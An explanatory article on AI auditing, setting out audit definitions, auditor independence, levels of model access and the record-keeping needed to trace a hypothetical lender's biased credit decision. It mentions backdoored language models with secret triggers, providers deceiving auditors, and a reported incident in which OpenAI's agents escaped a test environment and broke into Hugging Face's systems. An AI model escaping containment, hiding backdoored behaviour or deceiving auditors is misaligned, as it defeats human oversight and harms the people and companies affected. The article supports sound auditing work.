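# Explainability in AI auditing: what access to a model's logic and outputs lets auditors and developers establish

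## What an AI audit is and where explanations fit

An AI audit assesses an AI system against stated expectations so that people can hold someone accountable for what the system does. Auditors have examined hiring tools, welfare and credit models, criminal risk scores, recommendation feeds and large language models (the systems behind chatbots). AI auditing is new, but it borrows from finance, aerospace and medical devices, where audits are routine. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told interviewers for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the people and firms doing this work, that AI auditing was still "sort of an aspirational category".

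Explainability is the degree to which people can get correct and usable reasons for a system's outputs. Auditors care about it because nobody can understand most modern models by reading them. An auditor may know that a credit model scored an applicant too low for a loan, but not why. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining outputs. The European Union's AI Act treats explainability as a principle but, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out, prescribes no technique for achieving it. Auditors can also learn a great deal without explanations, by running test cases through a model and counting the results, so explanation methods should be judged by what they add to such testing.

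### What makes an assessment an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as its explicit or implied aim. The target must be a particular system, dataset or widely used algorithm, so the paper excludes studies of models that researchers trained themselves as demonstrations. It also excludes papers that measure fairness in the abstract, since they don't aim at accountability. The expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as specific as the four-fifths rule in American hiring, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. The paper also describes how audits usually proceed. Auditors discover a possible harm, specify the standard, measure the system against it, and report the results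 to those who should hear them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which concerns the companies building the most capable models, defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The purpose is to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. This definition widens the target from a model to a whole company. A bank's model could pass every test while the bank's staff overrode it for favoured customers, and only the wider audit would catch that.

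Both definitions distinguish an audit from an evaluation, which is any measurement of a system's properties. Developers routinely evaluate their own models. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call a product team's check of its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit, because the team has too much at stake. In practice, the word "audit" is used more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that many reused ordinary evaluation tools such as risk assessments. It concluded that they resemble evaluations more than formal audits. Readers therefore can't infer much from the word "audit" until they know who did the work and against what standard.

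### Who does the auditing

*Who Audits the Auditors?* divides auditors by their relationship to the company they audit. Internal (first-party) auditors work for the company, contracted (second-party) auditors are outsiders it hires, and independent (third-party) auditors have no contract with it. Of the 152 people who answered the paper's survey, 56 had taken part in an audit, and they were spread fairly evenly across the three groups.

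Internal auditors should have the best access to the system and the most direct contact with the engineers who could fix it, but the public seldom hears what they find. In one well-known exception, the press reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

Contracted auditors can see a good deal too, but on the client's terms. The candidate-screening firm pymetrics hired two academics, who examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. They published the full method and results. Critics still objected when pymetrics advertised the work as a third-party audit, because the company had paid for it and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, a competitor, hired the consultancy ORCAA, which read documents and interviewed people inside and outside the firm. Critics then accused HireVue of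 misrepresenting the results and of putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements are close to universal for contracted auditors, according to Sasha Costanza-Chock, one of the survey's authors, in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*

Independent auditors have less access to AI systems than other auditors, but they publish their findings and have done the most to make the public aware of harm. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, showed that a score American courts used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

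Authors label auditors differently, which matters when reading a claim of independence. Birhane and colleagues count every auditor with a contract as internal, even one hired from outside the company. Brundage and colleagues want "third-party" auditors to see confidential material, but companies mostly grant that access through individually negotiated contracts, so Birhane and colleagues would probably count many of these auditors as internal. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need confidential access because outsiders often cannot tell from public information under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Financial auditors have long worked from confidential records and published conclusions that others rely on. The HireVue episode is the argument against this arrangement.

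### A rejected loan application

A hypothetical lender uses a model that scores applicants on income, existing debt and a postcode index, which reflects how reliably past borrowers in a neighbourhood have repaid. The lender is the provider, meaning that it holds the model and would answer an auditor's requests. Ethnicity is not an input, but where ethnic groups live in different neighbourhoods, a postcode reveals a lot about ethnicity, so one group can still get lower scores. The lender rejects an applicant with a decent income and modest debt, and she suspects that her postcode stood in for her ethnicity.

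Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, use and performance. Suppose the lender publishes a model card, a short document listing a model's purpose, inputs, test results and known limits. The applicant could learn from the card that the lender uses a postcode index. The card would not tell her why the lender rejected her, because it describes the model's behaviour over thousands of people and contains nothing about her case. It also goes out of date. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes model cards as snapshots that staff usually compile by hand around a release, after which the system continues to change.

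She wants an explanation, for example that her postcode index lowered her score more than her debt did. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the American standards agency's guidance on AI risk, uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. Few writers distinguish the last two, and "explainability" ordinarily covers both.

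A system can also be explainable without being transparent. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Esposito (2023) argues that an explanation is a piece of communication and need not reveal how the system works. People explain themselves without describing what their neurons did, and the explanation works if the listener understands enough to respond or object. By the same reasoning, a lender could give useful reasons for a decision while the model stayed opaque. Esposito accepts that such reasons can differ from the process that produced the output. That may be acceptable to an applicant who only wants to know what to do next. It is a bigger problem for an auditor, because the audited party may have written the explanation, and the auditor then has to check whether it matches what the model computed.

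An explanation can also describe the wrong version of a model. Suppose the lender retrains its model every few months, and the applicant complains in the summer about a rejection in the spring. If an analyst runs her details through the current model, the explanation may be accurate for that model but not describe the one that rejected her. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records which data, model version and people produced an output. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for it with an imaginary bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators have to establish which version was running, with which settings, and who approved it, and they find the answers scattered across configuration files, experiment records and email threads. Tying an explanation to our applicant's rejection likewise requires a log of the version that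 scored her, the figures it received and the edition of the postcode index in use at the time.

If the lender bought the index from a data broker, the broker holds part of the index's history, so the records may have to extend beyond the lender. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes research on "decision provenance", according to which accountability depends on showing how data flows between organisations as well as on inspecting the model.

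A complete log may still contain no reason for a decision. An investigator could learn from her log that a certain version produced a certain score on a certain morning, that the score fell below the cut-off, and that a named committee had approved the version. None of this would explain why the postcode counted for so much or establish whether it should have. Some writers on traceability want records to do more. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) calls for records of how and for what purpose a system was created, in a way that explains its behaviour. One technical report on software defines traceability as the degree to which each element "establishes its reason for existing". *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes that definition and adds that somebody must still judge whether the reason is a good one, because nothing in a traced record decides this.

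Accountability is the relationship in which that judging happens. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a widely used account from public administration, describes an actor who must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Sanctions need not follow every time, but they have to be possible, or the actor is only volunteering information. Bovens explicitly says that transparency is not enough for accountability, because a published document may never reach a body whose job is to scrutinise it.

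For the applicant, the forum might be an ombudsman, a financial regulator or a court. Each would want the information that transparency supplies, a record tying that information to her case, and reasons it could weigh. She could have all three and still have no remedy if no such body exists, or if it has no power to act and nobody with power listens to it. Auditors often can't enforce their findings themselves. According to Bovens, public audit offices can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually leave it to a parliament to compel anyone to act. Diakopoulos similarly describes AI audits as information that other people have to take up and use. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

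### What an explanation might do for an auditor

An audit can be done without explanations. Verma and colleagues define auditability as a system's capacity to be assessed systematically and independently, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. For example, an auditor might only be able to submit applications to a lender and read the decisions. The auditor could still submit pairs of invented applicants with the same income and debt but postcodes from neighbourhoods with different ethnic make-up, count the rejections, and report a large gap as a finding.

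An explanation might reveal a fault that nobody was testing for. Paired applications help only an auditor who already suspects that the postcode affects the score. If the lender's model had thirty inputs, a list of the ones that moved each score most might lead an auditor to the postcode before anyone had thought to test it.

Once the auditor knows about a gap, an explanation might help locate its cause. The cause could be the postcode index, income figures that miss informal earnings, old lending records from which the model learned the prejudices of loan officers, or the cut-off. The rejection rates could look alike in all these cases, but the repairs would be quite different. NIST claims more generally that developers can debug and monitor explainable systems more easily, and that auditors can examine them more thoroughly.

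The applicant can also use an explanation to contest the decision. If she learned that her application was rejected because of the postcode index, she could check whether the lender had looked up an old address, or she could accept the facts and object that a neighbourhood's history should not count against her. A letter citing "insufficient score" would give her nothing specific to dispute.

Finally, explanations can help assign responsibility. A broker built the index, a data scientist chose to include it, and a committee approved the result. An explanation that traced the rejection to the index would narrow down who might be responsible, but the records would then have to show who made which choice and what they knew at the time.

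Different people use explanations for these purposes. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, lists developers, auditors, regulators and the subjects of AI systems as separate groups with their own objectives. An explanation that suits one group may be useless to another.

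### The main kinds of explanation

Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that an analyst computes them after the fact for a model that wasn't built to be read directly. A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. It might show an applicant how much her income, her debt and the postcode index each contributed to her low score. SHAP and LIME are the best-known attribution methods. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually the one nearest the original, for which the model would have decided differently. For example, it might show that the model would have approved the same applicant if she had slightly less debt.

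Rule-based explanations take the form of conditions. An anchor, the best-known type, is a condition under which the model's decision almost always stays the same, whatever the other inputs are. For the lender, an anchor might be a postcode index below one threshold and debt above another, if the model nearly always rejects such applicants however much they earn.

Some models are simple enough to need no separate explanation. If the lender scored people with a short table of points or a small tree of yes-or-no questions, a reviewer could work through every step of any decision by hand.

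Neural networks, the kind of model behind modern language systems, contain far too many numbers for that. Researchers instead study a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and try to work out what those numbers represent. In a lender's network, they might look for a pattern that tracks applicants' ethnicity even though no one gave the network their ethnicity.

A language model can also generate text that reads as its reasons for an answer, either as working before the answer or as a justification when someone asks for one. If the lender used a chatbot to make its decisions, a loan officer could ask it why the applicant was rejected and get several fluent paragraphs back.

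## Choosing the audit question and the access it needs

The rejected applicant suspects that the lender's model is biased. An auditor can't test that suspicion directly, because "biased" has several meanings and each requires different evidence. The auditor first has to restate it as a claim that evidence could disprove. That claim determines what access the lender has to provide.

### Turning a worry into a claim

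The applicant might mean that the lender rejects people from her ethnic group more often than others. She might mean that the model responds to postcode, so that two applicants with the same income and debt can get different decisions because of where they live. Or she might mean that the developers knew the postcode index worked against her group and accepted this. Each claim can be true without the others. Rejection rates can differ because incomes differ, even if postcode doesn't affect the model's decisions. A model can respond to postcode without producing a gap in rejection rates if all groups live in much the same neighbourhoods. A lender can also have a large gap that none of its staff ever looked for.

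The claim about rejection rates is the easiest to write down. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define a model's fairness gap as the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

For the lender, f(x) is the model's decision on application x (1 for a rejection, 0 for an approval), A marks the applicant's group, and E means the average. The auditor still has to decide which applicants to average over and how large a gap matters.

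The audit also needs enough applicants to tell a real gap from chance. If the model rejects 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another, the gap is ten percentage points, but the margin of error is about thirteen points either way, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, the margin shrinks to about four points, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

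*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test of this kind and compares it to a legal case. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that the lender complies with the rules, and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to abandon it. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance who carries the burden of proof and how strong the proof must be. If the auditor carries the burden and the lender hands over only 100 records per group, the lender keeps the presumption of compliance by withholding the evidence needed to overturn it.

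An audit can also go ahead without a definition of failure. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, in which auditors compare how often a tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. The law sets no ratio at which a tool fails, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and still comply.

### What queries alone can settle

Some claims are beyond the reach of any auditor who can only submit applications and read decisions. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, give an exact condition for the claims that are within reach. They imagine a data scientist who keeps a model hidden and answers an auditor's queries about it. A score s(h), between 0 and 1, measures how far a model h has the property that interests the auditor. The property is testable if, for any two models h₁ and h₂:

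if h₁(x) = h₂(x) for every input x, then s(h₁) = s(h₂).

An auditor can establish whether a model has a property through queries alone only if two models that agree on every input can't differ in that property. Queries reveal only how a model responds to inputs, so if one of two such models had the property and the other lacked it, no number of queries would show the auditor which one was answering.

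An auditor can calculate a model's sensitivity to postcode from its decisions alone. Yadav and colleagues define the score using all pairs of applications that are identical except for the postcode. It is the fraction of those pairs in which the model decides the two applications differently, so two models with the same decisions must have the same score. Their example, in which a home zip code stands in for race in loan rejections, is close to our lender. The auditor can estimate the score by querying random pairs, although some kinds of explanation greatly reduce the number needed.

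An auditor cannot verify data deletion by querying a model. Suppose a former customer asks two lenders to delete her records and retrain their models, and only one does so. Her records were a few lines among hundreds of thousands, so each lender's model is the same as before, and no query can show which lender complied. Yadav and colleagues exclude data deletion and privacy from their method because these are properties of the procedure that produced the model.

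An auditor also cannot establish from the model alone whether the developers knew about the postcode effect. Two lenders could run copies of the same model, one after reading an internal test that revealed the effect and the other without ever running a test. An auditor would have to read documents or talk to people to tell the two cases apart.

The auditor can test the claim about rejection rates once the set of applicants is fixed, since two identical models would reject the same people. But ethnicity isn't an input to the lender's model, so the auditor must get each applicant's ethnicity from somewhere else. Staff may also override the model, in which case the actual rejection rates depend on their decisions too. With a file of past decisions that includes each applicant's ethnic group, the auditor could settle the claim without access to the model.

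A testable property can still be very hard to test, because the definition covers every possible input. The lender's model has three inputs, so trying 100 values of each in every combination would take a million queries, which a computer could run quickly. With thirty inputs, the same exercise would take 10⁶⁰ queries. Language models accept far more prompts than that. Someone could train a language model with a backdoor, so that it misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The backdoor counts as testable because one query containing the phrase would expose it, but an auditor who doesn't know the phrase will almost certainly never type it.

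The condition also assumes that the provider answers honestly. Yadav and colleagues concede that the auditor cannot detect whether the answers come from an entirely different model. As a procedural remedy, they suggest that the provider give the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries. Without a safeguard like this, the lender could keep a well-behaved model for auditors and use another for customers.

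### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish four main kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs and see outputs. This is enough to run test sets, submit paired applications and try to provoke a language model into harmful answers.

Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model. The lender might show the auditor the raw score behind each yes or no. The auditor could then see that changing the postcode moved one applicant's score from 0.49 to 0.51, just across the cut-off, and moved another's from 0.10 to 0.45 without changing the decision. The decisions alone would have suggested that postcode mattered only for the first applicant. For a language model, grey-box access might mean seeing the probability of each possible next word, which shows how close the model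 came to a different answer.

White-box access gives the auditor a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, along with its activations and gradients. Gradients measure how much an output would shift if some number in the calculation changed slightly. They make the search for failures much more efficient because they indicate which change to an input would push the model furthest towards a mistake, whereas an auditor with black-box access has to guess. White-box access also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Developers often train a language model to withhold dangerous knowledge without removing that knowledge. If a few extra training examples make the model reveal it, the auditor has found a risk that ordinary questions would not have uncovered.

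Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests. For language models, Brundage and colleagues include "helpful-only" versions, made without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. An auditor can have outside-the-box access without white-box access, or the reverse. For example, an auditor with every weight of the lender's model might not know what its developers knew, and one with only the committee minutes might be unable to run the model.

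Outside-the-box access also varies in depth, from a model card to full records of training and testing. Even full records may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko (2026), for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. In the lender's case, half an hour with the data scientist who added the postcode index might save an auditor weeks of reading.

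### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need both white-box and outside-the-box access. Their first reason is that auditors who can only query a system can't try every possible input, so they rely on hunches about which ones matter and miss unusual failures such as backdoors. These auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model declines it or because a separate filter blocks the answer. In the second case, removing the filter brings the danger back.

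Black-box results can also mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical fairness test and still rely on biased reasoning, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to the test cases without fixing the flaw. When auditors find a failure, they learn little about how to fix it. The obvious remedy, training the model on the failing examples, may hide the symptom without removing the cause. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training.

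Queries can prove that a failure exists, but a finite number of them can't prove that none does unless the auditor adds assumptions about the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. To show that it doesn't, a black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which it didn't pander. A white-box auditor could also test whether a classifier can recover the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can, the model probably can't be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. That would be stronger evidence, although a failed search may only mean that the auditor's classifier was too weak.

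Casper and colleagues surveyed existing research and ran no audits to compare levels of access. Much of the research they cite concerns image classifiers and language models, which have an enormous number of possible inputs. The argument that there are too many inputs to test is much weaker for a credit model with three input variables.

Cen and Alur recommend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get. It exposes less of a company's trade secrets than access to the model's design would, and it needn't expose the personal data in the training set. It is also relatively cheap, and auditors can apply the same tests to models that are built quite differently. Cen and Alur accept that it can't establish what a developer intended and that it is a weak basis for telling a rejected applicant what recourse she has. They would therefore add further access when the audit needs it.

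The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A minimum level of access can be necessary without being sufficient, and Casper and colleagues ask for deeper access where people want more scrutiny. Under both positions, an auditor can start with queries to find out whether the model responds to postcode, but needs more than queries to find out what the developers knew. The papers differ in emphasis over the default level of access. Cen and Alur begin with queries and ask what would justify more, while Casper and colleagues think queries alone leave too much unexamined for a rigorous audit of a powerful system.

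The difference may matter more in practice, because a company can treat the minimum as all it must provide. Casper and colleagues mention that Google, while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, asserted that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

Goyal and colleagues, who include Cen, later measured how much access helps with particular questions. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see. In one experiment, the auditors estimated the fairness gaps of small classifiers with five inputs each. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only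 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor can calculate a fairness gap from outputs, as the difference between two averages.

Another experiment tested whether artificial auditors could detect a dishonest provider. For some queries, the provider chose a similar input that would get the opposite decision and returned the model's response to that input instead. Our lender, for example, could answer a query about the auditor's invented applicant from a poor neighbourhood by reporting the model's approval of a similar applicant. Auditors that saw only decisions scored 0.50, no better than guessing, on a measure where 1 means perfect separation of honest answers from manipulated ones. Seeing the raw score added 0.08 on average, seeing the network layer nearest the output added 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped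 because it still contains traces of the application the model actually processed.

Even with access to every layer, the average across all budgets was only about 0.7, and these were tiny models that the researchers trained on synthetic data. Still, with the same classifiers, auditors needed almost no internal access to answer a question about outputs but a good deal to tell whether the provider was lying. An auditor who plans to rely on queries should therefore ask early how to confirm that the answers came from the model in use.

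### Secrecy, security and privacy

Companies object that inside access could leak their trade secrets, and that stolen weights could help people misuse a powerful model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can analyse weights without being able to take them away. The provider keeps the model on its own servers and lets the auditor run any analysis there, which they call "de facto" white-box access. In a variant, the auditor develops tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then sends the tests to the provider to run on the real model and data.

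The hard part is deciding which results may leave the server. A small subset of the weights would probably reveal little, but a table of weights multiplied by activations might let someone reconstruct the model, even though it doesn't contain the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues conclude that the provider needs a way to challenge particular requests before an adjudicator. They also admitted in 2024 that nobody had yet designed an interface that was at once comprehensive, flexible and secure.

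If a remote interface is too restrictive, auditors can work in a secure room on the provider's premises. The precedent is nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit facilities in person. On-site auditing costs more than remote access, but the auditors can work freely and the weights never leave the building.

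Legal duties cover what auditors remember after an audit. Financial auditors sign non-disclosure clauses and agree terms of engagement with each client, and American law adds common standards and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies already run a similar risk of leaks with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) likewise consider leaks by outside evaluators possible but unlikely. They add that supporting evaluators takes up company staff's time.

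Secrecy is also a weaker reason to limit auditors to black-box access than it may seem. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used ordinary query access to infer characteristics of hidden models, extract training data and train imitations. Companies already accept that risk when they offer query access to attract customers.

The privacy objection mostly concerns data about people. To compare rejection rates, the auditor needs real applicants' records and their ethnicity, which is sensitive. A lender might instead offer synthetic records, which imitate the statistics of the real ones without describing real people. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns against this, because it found that synthetic data tended to hide disparities between groups, so audits underestimated bias. Incomplete data carried a similar risk. The paper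 concludes that privacy and access are compatible, and that companies shouldn't use privacy as an excuse for refusing data. The lender could let the auditor analyse real records in the same secure room and take away only totals.

Cryptographic techniques called zero-knowledge proofs may eventually remove part of the problem, because a provider could use them to prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. Yadav and colleagues suggest this approach, but their own auditing method doesn't yet include it.

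These safeguards address the fear of leaks, but not a company's other reason to limit access, which is that auditors might find something embarrassing. A confidentiality agreement that stops an auditor from sharing model weights can also stop the auditor from publishing findings, as critics complained about HireVue's audit. So the terms of access have to specify what the auditor may report as well as see.

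### What auditors of frontier models get

Outside auditors get access to the most capable language models mainly because developers choose to give it. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues reported that third parties often got only black-box access, through the same kind of interface that customers use. Government institutes in the United States and Britain had been given deeper access for tests before some releases, as had two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, in pilot projects. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators typically lacked time and technical information as well as access. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

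Access grew quickly over the rest of the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before answering. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned a risk report by Anthropic, METR saw five passages that the public version omitted, saw a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

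The limits of voluntary access became obvious in the summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three METR researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. California's frontier AI law didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly.

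Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even unlimited queries to the finished model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outside testers have traditionally received the final version shortly before release, when a company may already have been using the model internally for months. The risk also depends on facts that testers can't learn from any version of the model, such as whether the company monitors all its internal uses of it. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

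Companies have begun to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic promised to do so in September 2026, and in October its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started with "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

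OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), and may talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months. One claim it will assess is that training gave the models no incentive to work secretly against their developers. Nobody could settle this by querying a finished model. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

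As evaluators have gained access to more information, the tightest restrictions have shifted to what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore tell how much they have to take on trust.

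Similarly, OpenAI's terms let it ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They also bar Apollo Research from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This could matter a great deal for questions such as what the developers knew, where a conversation may be the best evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can still report the refusal.

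Working inside a company may also make auditors less willing to criticise it. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture". The arrangements also differ between companies because there are no common rules. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

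### Matching the access to the question

The table gives the least access that could settle each question, assuming the provider answers honestly unless the question is about honesty. An auditor may want more access to work faster or find the cause of a problem.

| Audit question | Evidence that could settle it | Least sufficient access |
|---|---|---|
| Does the lender reject one ethnic group more often? | Past decisions, with each applicant's group | Outside-the-box: decision records only, with no access to the model |
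| Would the model itself produce a gap among a given set of applicants? | The model's decisions on those applicants, with each applicant's group | Black-box, plus data on real applicants |
| Does the model respond to postcode? | Decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in postcode | Black-box |
| How strongly does postcode move an applicant's score when the decision stays the same? | Raw scores for the same pairs | Grey-box |
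| Do the provider's answers come from the model and input it claims? | Internal signals that match the submitted input, or answers from a trusted third party who holds the model | Grey-box, or black-box through the third party |
| Does the lender's network track ethnicity internally? | Activations for applicants whose ethnicity the auditor knows | Grey-box if it includes the relevant activations, otherwise white-box |
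| Does a language model retain a dangerous ability that training has suppressed? | The model's behaviour after further training | White-box, or an interface that permits fine-tuning |
| Did the lender delete a customer's data and retrain? | Training data, code and records of the retraining | Outside-the-box |
| Did the developers know about the postcode effect and accept it? | Internal test results, messages, approvals and interviews | Outside-the-box, including access to staff |
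| Did training reward a language model for working against its developers? | Training data, reward records and checkpoints | Outside-the-box, plus the ability to run the checkpoints |

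## Tracing a decision through records and legal duties

An explanation can describe the wrong version of a model, so an auditor has to reconstruct the applicant's rejection from records before explaining it.

### Reconstructing one decision

The auditor starts with the log entry for the decision. It should contain the time, an identifier for the application, and the inputs as the model received them, which may differ from what the applicant wrote on the form. For example, the lender's software looks up her postcode index before the model runs. If the software used an old address, the auditor has found a fault without examining the model. If the lender never logged the inputs, the auditor has to guess them from the form, so nobody can rerun the decision with confidence.

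The auditor then needs the exact version of the model, the code that prepared its inputs, and the edition of the postcode index in use. Nobody can tell whether an explanation describes the right model without knowing the version. In a guide to record-keeping, the AAI Institute recommends a unique identifier for every dataset and every training run, so that someone can trace a model back to the data that produced it. An auditor who lacks the training data may be able to reproduce the rejection but not find out where the model learned to penalise her postcode.

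The log should also record the cut-off, because a lender can raise it without changing the model. If the lender kept no record of the change, the auditor can reproduce the applicant's score but can't tell whether it met the cut-off on the day of the decision.

A loan officer may also have overridden the model. If the model approved the applicant and the officer rejected her, an explanation of the model's output doesn't explain the rejection. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that an organisation chart is not enough to show that people supervise the system. It wants a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the events that trigger a review, and a route for escalating cases. Without a record of what the reviewer did, nobody can tell whether a person or the model made the decision, and the applicant's legal rights can depend on which it was.

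With these records, the auditor can run the logged inputs through the archived model and should compare both the raw score and the decision with the log. If the scores differ, at least one record is wrong or missing, and the auditor should find out which before computing any explanation.

The lender's small model always gives the same score for the same inputs, but a language model often gives different answers because it usually generates text partly at random. If the lender had used a chatbot, the auditor could rerun the application a hundred times to estimate how often the chatbot would reject it, but the reruns would not confirm why it gave the answer in the log.

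### A correct explanation of the wrong model

Suppose the lender rejected the applicant in spring and retrained its model in early summer. Both versions start from 620 points for a reference applicant with an average income, no debt and an average postcode index, then add or subtract points for each way the actual applicant differs. The cut-off is 600.

| | Spring version | Summer version |
|---|---|---|
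| Reference applicant | 620 | 620 |
| Her income | +15 | +10 |
| Her debt | −10 | −35 |
| Her postcode index | −45 | −10 |
| Her score | 580 | 585 |
| Decision | Reject | Reject |

When she complains in August, an analyst runs her details through the summer version and tells her that debt was the main reason for her rejection. That is correct for the summer version, which would have approved her with no debt, but the spring version made the decision. The spring version would still have rejected her without debt, at 590 points, but would have approved her, at 625 points, if her postcode index had been average.

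The error also hides the postcode effect she complained about. If the auditor tests the summer version with an average postcode index, her score rises only to 595 and the model still rejects her, so the postcode seems not to have mattered. Both versions reject her, so the auditor would notice the error only by comparing the rerun's score of 585 with the 580 in the log.

### Decisions with several components

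A rerun is harder to interpret when several programs contribute to a decision. Suppose the lender also has a fraud filter, which flagged the applicant by mistake, and her score was too low. Either was enough to deny her the loan, so she would still be refused if the auditor switched off only the filter or ignored only the score. An auditor who tested one component at a time would conclude that neither was responsible.

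In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in recommender systems. In the system they built, nine search routines propose items such as films, another step combines the proposals, and a ranking model picks ten to display. One user's list left out *Mary Poppins*. Switching off one routine that had never proposed the film changed nothing. Switching off three other routines also left the film out, but switching off all four moved it up to sixth place. The first routine had been keeping the film off the list by supporting competing items.

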